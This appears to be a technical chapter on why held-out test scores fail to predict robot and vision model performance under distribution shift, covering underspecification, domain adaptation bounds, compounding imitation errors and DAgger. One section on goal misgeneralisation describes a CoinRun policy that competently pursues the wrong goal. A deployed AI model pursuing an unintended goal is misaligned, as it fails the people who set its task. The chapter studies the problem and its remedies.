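D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The team then tested them on two harder image sets. ImageNet-C adds defects such as blur or simulated snow to the ordinary test images, here at the highest intensity. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

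The team ran the same tests on 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on some 300 million images. They shared one pretrained network and differed only in how their final training on ImageNet began and proceeded. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
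| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7 points) | 51.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 accuracies was 0.11 points on unaltered images and more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 networks will typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point on unaltered ones. A network's accuracy on unaltered images also did little to predict its accuracy on images with defects. The confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero, although 50 networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

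On ObjectNet the networks had nearly equal accuracy but often gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes. ObjectNet's images match only 113 ImageNet classes, and the networks already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in those classes. The networks were also wrong on about three-quarters of ObjectNet images, and they can disagree even when both are wrong. Still, equal accuracy does not mean that the networks fail on the same objects, which matters when deciding what a robot can safely handle.

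Pretraining on more data helped but did not remove the variation. The BiT networks were more accurate on every test and disagreed less often, on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images. But on images with altered contrast, their accuracies varied more than twice as much as those of the smaller networks. All 30 BiT networks started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment could not measure any variation from pretraining itself.

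In a language experiment from the same paper, the team pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different random seeds, then adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team also measured how strongly each model associated professions with a gender and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with almost the same accuracy relied on this shortcut to quite different degrees. Part of the difference depended systematically on the pretraining seed.

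These experiments are from 2020, and current VLAs build on much larger models and far more data. The results show that pretraining did not eliminate underspecification at that time, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is in a current robot policy. Measuring that would require training several copies of the policy with different seeds and testing them all under the same changed conditions. On a physical robot, an 11-point difference between two copies would be hard to detect with 100 rollouts each, given the margin of 13.6 points.

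The paper's study of retinal images more closely resembles the situation of a robot with a new camera. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the last training stage, and tested them on images from a camera type that was absent from the training data. They scored each copy by the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The scores varied more on the new camera's images than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation was still unlikely to be due to chance after allowing for sample size (p = 0.007).

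For the four familiar camera types, two of the ten copies gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. The difference between them appeared only with the new type, where one copy's probabilities matched clearly better than the other's. A clinic that installed one of these models would have to test it with its own camera to find out how far to trust its probabilities.

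### Stress tests

The tests with altered images and an unfamiliar camera are stress tests, which are designed to check a specific behaviour that the held-out score does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test.

- A stratified evaluation divides an ordinary test set by some property and scores each part. Sorting a pedestrian detector's errors by lighting, as in the glare example, is a stratified evaluation.
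- A shifted evaluation scores the model on a different distribution. Engineers can create one by altering existing inputs, as in ImageNet-C, or by collecting new ones in a different way, as in ObjectNet.
- A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an individual input and checks whether the output responds as it should. If someone replaces the red mug with a blue one and leaves everything else in place, the robot's reach should stay the same.

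Contrastive evaluations can reveal problems that an average hides. If changing a mug's colour makes a policy fail in ten scenes where it used to succeed, and succeed in ten where it used to fail, its success rate stays the same even though the policy's behaviour depends on colour.

Somebody has to think of a behaviour before a stress test can check for it. In the open world this leaves the same gap as Dietterich's list of known hazards, because a policy can pass every test and still rely on a shortcut that nobody suspected.

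### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that the ordinary test score is a better guide to performance under changed conditions than D'Amour's results imply. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the distribution it was trained on against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line was usually well below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

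The line is straight on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy under the old conditions has 75.8% under the new ones, and a model with 97.7% has 91.9%.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The experiment nearest to robotics used 39 models that estimate the position and orientation of objects in computer-generated images. When the team changed the lighting and textures, R² was 0.975. The fit was looser for images from wildlife cameras in new locations, with an R² of 0.88 for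 pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

Where the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift held, models still followed it when they were larger, trained longer or given more data of the same kind. Any improvement in ordinary accuracy therefore came with an improvement under the shift. A team in that position will usually choose well by picking the model with the best held-out score.

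A change of place does not always lower accuracy. However, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and countries, and models with standard training did substantially worse under the shift in all ten. In one, a model that identifies land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

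But Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially, so WILDS can't show how common such drops are. According to a Stanford AI Lab post about the benchmark, the team also examined data from autonomous driving, policing and computational biology, but either saw no substantial drop or found that differences in performance had causes other than the shift. The paper reports that a change of location did not lower performance in object recognition for driving. By contrast, some of the online mapping methods tested on nuScenes did far worse in new locations. So a new city may make lane mapping much less accurate while having little effect on car recognition.

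### When better test scores go with worse performance elsewhere

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. One example was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used for tumour detection. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship, and training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

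Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined this collection more closely. They took ten networks that its creators had trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals and at the new one moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed, though the changes at the familiar hospitals were small. When the team used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features, the accuracies covered a wider range and the pattern became obvious. Both accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which gains at the familiar hospitals came with losses at the new one.

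The team then showed how earlier studies could have missed this trade-off. When they plotted all ten networks together but kept only the models trained for ten passes, the trade-off disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals and widely varying accuracy at the new one. Studies that keep only models with excellent held-out scores have the same problem, because they discard the models that would reveal the trade-off. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, but they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common these are in general.

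Their explanation begins with a linear model that predicts y from some features with a stable relation to y and others whose relation changes between environments. Adding an unstable feature lowers the expected loss on the training distribution, because the feature is informative there, but raises the loss in a new environment if its relation to y changes enough. The ink marks cause harm in this way, and the harm can develop gradually during training as a model comes to rely more on such features.

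Errors in the data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer, can reverse the slope of the line. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under a shift that meets certain conditions on the noise and these features. Robot demonstrations contain both, since people make mistakes while recording them and cameras capture much that is irrelevant to the task.

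### How both findings can be true

The results of D'Amour and of Miller conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two teams compared different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues included everything from weak classifiers to the best networks of the time, while the 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared were practically tied. Suppose accuracies under some shift have a standard deviation of 15 points across models of all kinds, and a line accounts for 99% of the variance. Ignoring the probit scale, the standard deviation around the line is then 15 × √0.01, or 1.5 points. That spread would be almost invisible on a plot of all the models, but it is more than half the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. A line can therefore help a team choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not among ten strong ones.

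The kind of shift also matters. Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple setting, where the inputs for each of two classes follow a normal distribution and the shift rescales the distributions and moves them in a random direction. The proof requires this direction to be independent of the models, and they note that the line can break if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. D'Amour and colleagues constructed such a case with simple neural networks, choosing a small shift that tripled one network's expected loss but barely affected another that was equally accurate on the training distribution.

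Real conditions are not usually adversarial, but they can remove a feature that some models use and others don't. If a new hospital stains its tissue slides differently, the models that relied on the old stain do worse. Slightly different photographs of the same kinds of object don't affect any one model much more than the others, so the models' ranking stays the same. Teney and colleagues propose, informally, that under mild shifts, models with higher original test scores also tend to score higher in the new conditions, and that larger shifts make more of the useful features misleading, which removes or reverses that relationship. Under extreme shifts, no model does well.

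A robotics team therefore cannot tell from the held-out score alone which situation it is in. It could test several models, including some with lower held-out scores, on a modest sample from the new conditions. If the models rank in the same order there, the team has some reason to keep using the held-out test to choose between models under that shift, though not under others.

### A bound on the error in a new place

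Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a mathematical limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a model h on each. For every h in a family of models H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ + λ

The first term, ε_S(h), is the ordinary error rate, which an i.i.d. test estimates.

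Any two models in H have a probability of disagreeing on a source input and a probability of disagreeing on a target input. The discrepancy Δ is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of models in H. It equals half the HΔH-divergence and was originally written ½d_HΔH(S, T). Estimating Δ requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the joint error of h*, the model in H with the lowest sum of source and target error, so λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). When λ is large, no model in H does well on both source and target, so training on source data cannot be expected to find a good model for the target.

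The proof compares h with h* in three steps.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, either h and h* disagree on it or h* is wrong too. So ε_T(h) is at most the target disagreement between h and h*, plus ε_T(h*).
2. By the definition of Δ, the target disagreement between h and h* is at most their source disagreement plus Δ.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So their source disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

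Adding these up gives the bound, ε_S(h) + Δ + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). If the source error is 5%, the discrepancy is 10 points and the joint error is 3%, the target error is at most 18%.

Underspecification tends to make Δ large, because it can produce models that agree on source inputs but disagree on target inputs, and Δ measures that difference in disagreement. Pairs of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed, on average, on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in the shared classes and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Δ is therefore at least 26 points for these test sets and any model family that contains the networks, and the bound adds the ordinary error and λ to it.

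A large bound does not mean the model will fail, since the bound is only an upper limit. Miller and colleagues point out that this kind of theory cannot explain the linear trends they found. Under the theory, target accuracy is predictable only when it must be close to source accuracy, but they found that it could be much lower and still be predictable.

More seriously, engineers can't check λ without labels from the target distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a term that nobody can estimate and that reflects how hard the problem was to begin with. To apply the bound without target labels, engineers have to assume that λ is small, which is an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

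No method can avoid making some such assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states an impossibility result for targets that contain inputs absent from the source. For example, suppose a pedestrian detector must answer yes or no and is trained only on daytime images. In one possible world, a given night image shows a pedestrian. In another, the identical image shows only a shadow, and the right answers to all other night images are also reversed. The daytime data are the same in both worlds, so the training program returns the same model. That model is right about each night image in exactly one of the two worlds. Its two error rates at night therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

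Collecting unlabelled night images would not help, because they look the same in both worlds. Processing the images to make day and night hard to tell apart would not help either, because it adds no correct labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions about the two distributions must hold for a program to learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

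People would dismiss one of the two worlds as absurd because of what they know about pedestrians and shadows, not because of the daytime images. Engineers can supply such knowledge in several ways. They can assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same and make sure that the training data include every kind of input, as the reweighting method for covariate shift requires. They can also build a known rule into the model, or collect data from several places and identify unreliable features by how they change between them. The guarantee in each case depends on how well the assumption holds.

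### Goal misgeneralisation

The examples so far concern models that give a wrong answer. A policy that acts over many steps can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here means only what the policy's behaviour tends to bring about.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the policy could still get through the levels, but it would miss the coin and carry on to the right-hand end.

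This is a form of underspecification. In the training levels, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earn the same reward, so scores on more levels of that kind can't distinguish them. But which behavior training produces need not be random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that with the coin in the middle of the level, the policy typically ignored it on the way to the end. A robot fails in a similar way when it carries out a familiar task instead of the one in its instructions, as happened in trials described in a later section.

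Varying the coin's position during training reduced the problem, and a little variation helped more than a large number of levels without it. The 2021 researchers placed the coin at random in a share of the training levels, and policies skipped it less often as that share grew. In the 2022 experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the policy to learn to find it anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a policy that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right and still learned the wrong goal.

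The same 2023 work reports that a different training method, ACE, produced a policy with the intended goal even though the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. This policy kept learning in the test levels, where the coin was elsewhere, but received no information about reward there. Such experience can show that the coin is no longer at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the designers wanted, just as unlabelled night images can't show which shapes are pedestrians. The method must therefore contain some assumption that favours the coin. These CoinRun results all come from one simple game, and a robot in a home would face many more such coincidences, most of which its designers would not have noticed.

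## How do a robot's own actions break the assumption?

Unlike the image classifiers in the last section, a robot policy influences its own inputs, because each action changes what the camera records next. So even in the kitchen where engineers recorded every demonstration, the policy's inputs depend on one another and follow a different distribution from the recordings.

### Correlated inputs within a rollout

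A single trip usually has one kind of weather, so errors that look rare and scattered in a shuffled test set can all occur on the same trip.

Suppose a delivery drone's detector misses trees in 2% of frames, and the drone crashes if it misses the same tree five frames in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen about once in 300 million approaches, since 0.02⁵ is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Now suppose that 4% of trips are foggy, and that the detector misses half the frames at random in fog and none in clear weather. The overall rate is still 2%, but the chance of five misses in a row is 0.04 × 0.5⁵, or one in 800. A test on shuffled frames would give the same accuracy in both cases.

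Sinha and colleagues ask how a robot could distinguish consistent errors, which come from changed conditions, from sporadic ones it can tolerate. They also ask how many missed detections in a row cause a failure. In 2022 they considered it a largely open problem to detect harmful shifts during operation, with guarantees, without assuming i.i.d. inputs.

Whole rollouts can still be independent of one another if engineers draw the starting conditions independently and leave the policy unchanged. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the share of rollouts that succeed.

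### Inputs that depend on the policy

Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that learns to predict how other agents around it behave. Its engineers might collect the training data with a slow, cautious policy. If the drone then uses those predictions to fly aggressively, it encounters situations that never arose in the cautious flights, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate, even though only the drone's own behaviour has changed. This kind of shift can affect any learned component whose inputs depend on the robot's movements, even if ordinary software makes the decisions. The robot can limit the shift, for example by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

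Imitation learning has the same problem. Suppose the demonstrator always approaches a mug with the gripper centred on the handle. If the learned policy drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera shows a view that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action is then partly a guess and may move the gripper further off. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that people usually treat imitation learning as an ordinary supervised problem with i.i.d. data, although the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will be tested.

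A state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. Held-out demonstrations measure a policy's error in the states the demonstrator reaches, but the policy's success depends on its error in the states it reaches itself. Changing the policy changes those states, so engineers can't record one test set in advance that suits every candidate policy.

### How mistakes compound

Suppose a policy imitates an expert, which may be a person or a program, on a task of T steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the step went perfectly. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy's action at step t differs from the expert's, in the states that the expert reaches at that step. The average of εₜ over all steps is ε, which can be estimated from held-out demonstrations. If a mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the policy's total cost would exceed the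 expert's by at most εT on average. Ross and Bagnell showed that the extra cost can instead grow with the square of T.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the expert, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be in states that no demonstration contains, where its error rate could be anything. At worst, it loses the current step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps.
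3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, and the εₜ add up to εT, this sum is at most εT².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the result as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT², where J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert.

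For example, a policy might make mistakes at an average rate of ε = 0.0001 per step over rollouts of T = 500 steps, or 50 seconds at ten actions a second. If mistakes did not affect later states, the policy would lose an average of 0.05 steps per rollout. Suppose instead that each mistake ruins all the remaining steps. The average loss is then about 12.5 steps per rollout if mistakes are equally likely at every step. In the worst case, all the mistakes come at the first step, so 5% of rollouts lose all 500 steps and the average loss is 25.

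Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the previous one. A mistake makes all later predictions wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the same ε and T, the formula for this example gives about 12 wrong predictions per sequence.

The number of lost steps grows with the square of T because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose afterwards. If engineers record only whether each rollout succeeded, the number of lost steps no longer matters. At most a share εT of rollouts (5% here) contain any mistake, so the bound on additional failures grows only in proportion to T.

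Many mistakes are also easy to undo. A robot that wipes slightly outside the intended strip of table can move back within a few steps, but a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy makes mistakes at rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, this limit is 0.25 steps in the example. For the dropped glass, u can be as large as T, so the limit can again reach 25 steps.

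This better result requires the policy to have a low error rate in the states it reaches when it acts, and good performance on held-out demonstrations does not establish that. An expert's ability to recover from a mistake also does not help a policy that has never been shown how to recover.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm whose training data include states that the policy itself reaches.

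1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. They run this policy and record the states it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

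In early rounds, the expert can also control the robot part of the time. Early policies make many mistakes, so without this help much of the new data would come from states that a better policy would never reach.

The theory guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The guarantee is therefore weak if no policy in the chosen family can imitate the expert in all of those states. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum), and neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

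Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. The policy trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

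In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitation policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training and learned to escape. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, they travelled 3,030 units on average when the expert shared control in early training rounds, and 2,980 when it did not.

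The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as an extra input. Accuracy was 83.6% when the model always trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depended on the model's own output, so there was less shift to correct.

The expert's job in DAgger is difficult. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each action. A person teaching a physical robot has to specify the right motor command for an arm that someone else, or a half-trained policy, is moving. Someone also has to let the policy make mistakes near people and breakable objects. A later section covers a related approach, collecting corrections from robots already in use.

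### When more demonstrations are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the quadratic penalty is not inherent in behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell held the error per step fixed as the task got longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as T grows.

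A simplified version of their argument treats each whole demonstration as one example. Suppose there are M candidate policies, including the expert's, and all are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same state. The training program picks a policy that matches all n demonstrations from beginning to end.

1. Consider a bad candidate, whose actions would differ from the expert's somewhere in more than a share p of the expert's rollouts. The probability that it matches n independent demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn).
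2. The probability that any bad candidate matches all the demonstrations is therefore at most Me^(−pn).
3. Setting this equal to δ, the accepted risk, and solving for p gives p = ln(M/δ)/n.

p does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.7%. A policy that matches the expert throughout a rollout gets the same result, so its success rate is at most 1.7 points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If performance is measured by the number of steps lost in a task of T steps, the policy loses at most 0.017T more than the expert on average, which grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

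The family of candidates must contain the expert's policy or a very close match, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step. If it had a separate rule for each step, with M choices for each, there would be M^T candidates, and ln(M^T) = T ln M would bring back the factor of T. Foster and colleagues' general result also requires training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Summed over a rollout, this loss measures how likely the policy was to produce the expert's entire sequence of actions.

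For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues also show that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better in general without further assumptions about the family of policies. They can still help in particular tasks, as DAgger did in Super Tux Kart. If the expert's actions vary at random, the guarantee is weaker, and the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's may shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

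### Continuous actions

The argument above requires the policy to match the expert exactly in most rollouts. That is possible in chess, where the policy chooses from a list of legal moves. A robot's joint angles and forces are continuous, so if the expert turns a joint by 30 degrees, the learned policy might turn it by 30.02. Its actions then differ from the expert's in every rollout, so p is 100% and the argument guarantees nothing.

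Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. They assume that small disturbances die out both on their own and when the expert is in control. They also assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that a small change in the state produces a small change in its action. The training program has only the demonstrations and no model of how the system responds to actions. In some such systems, any learned policy that is also smooth and deterministic has an error in use at least e^(cT) times the error achievable on the expert's data, where T is the length of the task and c is a positive constant. Adding noise of the same size in every state does not help.

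A policy can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a gripper's sideways error in millimetres, x, changes according to xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ, where uₜ is the policy's correction. With no correction, the error shrinks by 10% per step. In the demonstrations, the expert's sideways error never exceeds 0.1 millimetres, and the expert applies no sideways correction. A policy that learned uₜ = 0.15xₜ would be wrong by at most 0.015 millimetres on these demonstrations, so it would look excellent. In use, however, xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ, and the error grows by 5% per step. An initial error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 13 millimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

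In this example, a policy that did nothing would be safe and match the expert. The proof uses pairs of systems, each with its own expert, in which doing nothing is safe but imitates both experts badly. Each expert's actions would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system the robot is in. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two.

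Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems in which disturbances grow on their own. In such systems, exponential error can be unavoidable for any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it produces.

These theorems describe worst cases, so a typical robot arm may not behave this way, but they do show that Foster and colleagues' result does not carry over to continuous control without further assumptions. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, turn actions into tokens from a fixed list, which makes the problem more like chess, where the choices are finite. But human demonstrations are continuous, so these policies can reproduce them only to within a rounding error.

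### Action chunks and disturbed demonstrations

Many current robot policies already use techniques that these theorems do not rule out. One is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy uses a new camera image. If a task has 500 steps and each chunk has eight actions, the policy makes only 63 decisions. Its errors have fewer chances to affect its own inputs, and a stable system can damp them while a chunk runs. But a robot making ten moves a second cannot react for 0.8 seconds if somebody moves the cup.

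Diffusion policies, which produce an action by repeatedly refining random noise, are another exception to the theorem for stable systems. Engineers usually justify them by noting that people perform the same task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may also help when the robot has only one way of doing the task to copy.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested these methods in simulation on one of the difficult systems from their proof. Errors compounded strongly under ordinary behaviour cloning and less under a diffusion policy, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced them further. But a robot that received no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. Its errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, because the system was stable by itself. Because this system was designed to be hard, the result is better evidence of the mechanism than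 of how much chunking helps an ordinary robot.

Better demonstrations can also prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works, and that errors compound only to a limited extent, if the expert's data are spread out enough around the usual path. This holds even for systems that would be unstable without the expert's control. In the gripper example, demonstrations with sideways errors of up to 5 millimetres would reveal the bad policy, because its correction would be wrong by up to 0.75 millimetres instead of 0.015.

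*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the lower bounds as evidence that changing the learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential error, and analyses chunking and exploratory demonstrations as remedies. In an exploratory demonstration, engineers disturb the robot slightly and record how the expert corrects it. These corrections provide some of the recovery data that DAgger collects, without putting an unfinished policy in control.

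### Copying the previous action

A policy can also fail because the expert's previous action predicts the next one too well. For example, if a person demonstrates waiting at a red light for 30 seconds and then driving for 30 seconds, a recording with ten actions a second contains 600 actions, and the action changes only once, from braking to accelerating. A policy that ignores the light and repeats the previous action would be right at 599 steps, or 99.8% of the time, so it would score higher on held-out demonstrations like this one than a policy that reads the light correctly in 99% of frames.

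When the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by braking and copies its previous action, it will keep braking. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. The previous action is a shortcut in the sense of the last section, but here the policy itself produces the misleading feature.

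More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because copying the previous action would predict those equally well. Removing the previous action from the inputs may not help either, since two successive images show whether the car is moving. DAgger can correct the problem because it runs the policy during training. When the policy gets stuck at a green light, the expert labels that state "accelerate". These new examples show that the light matters even when the car has been braking.

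### Held-out error and rollout success

Because rollouts on physical robots are slow and expensive, engineers often compare policies by their error on held-out demonstrations. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. When a robot moves a bottle, most of the recording shows it carrying the bottle through the air, where many routes are equally good. A harmless detour therefore adds a large error, while a small misalignment during the grasp that makes the task fail barely changes the average.

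Huang and colleagues therefore measure the error only during critical intervals, such as grasping or aligning an object. An AI agent identifies these intervals from the video of each demonstration. The method also processes the policy's outputs as the robot would during a rollout, for instance by averaging overlapping action chunks, and allows for small differences in timing.

They compared both measures with the success rates of 27 versions of VLA policies in a simulator with 49 tasks. The versions differed in design, size, training time and amount of training data. A perfect error measure would have a rank correlation of −1 with success, so the policy with the lowest error would always succeed most often. The table also shows how many percentage points of success a team would lose by choosing the policy with the lowest error instead of the best-performing one.

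| Policies or conditions compared | Rank correlation, ordinary MSE | Rank correlation, critical intervals | Success given up, ordinary MSE | Success given up, critical intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 policies | −0.61 | −0.87 | 42.5 points | 0 |
| Five policies with different training times | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Five policies with different amounts of data | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 points | 0 |
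| Objects in new positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Tasks absent from training | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 points | 12.0 points |

Ordinary MSE ranked the policies perfectly when they differed only in training time, but almost in reverse order when they differed in the amount of training data. A team relying on it would have concluded that more data made the robot worse. That comparison involved only five policies, but choosing by ordinary MSE among all 27 would have selected a policy with a success rate 42.5 points below the best one's.

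The results under changed conditions are less reliable, partly because many policies almost never succeeded with new textures or new tasks, so they were hard to rank. The held-out demonstrations for these comparisons came from the changed conditions, so a team that wanted to use this method for a new kitchen would first have to record demonstrations there.

On a physical robot arm, the team compared four policies on each of four tasks. The new measure ranked all four policies correctly for pouring water and for arranging a computer mouse in new environments, where ordinary MSE had a rank correlation of −0.80. A perfect ranking would score −1, so with four policies MSE swapped only one pair of neighbours. The results were worse for the other two tasks, where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. For unplugging a cable in new environments, both measures ranked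 the policies partly in the wrong order, with a correlation of +0.40. A policy can have a high error simply because it learned one person's style and is tested on another's.

Huang and colleagues don't claim that their measure can replace rollouts. It doesn't capture how the world responds to the policy's actions, so it can't show that a solution missing from the demonstrations is valid. Averaging overlapping chunks partly imitates how errors build up, but the camera images still come from the expert's run. The method is also less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory, where errors have more time to compound.

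### Practice in simulation

Reinforcement learning also trains a policy on the states it reaches itself, but uses a reward instead of the expert's labels. This is slow and can be dangerous on a physical robot, so Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the training into a simulator in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*.

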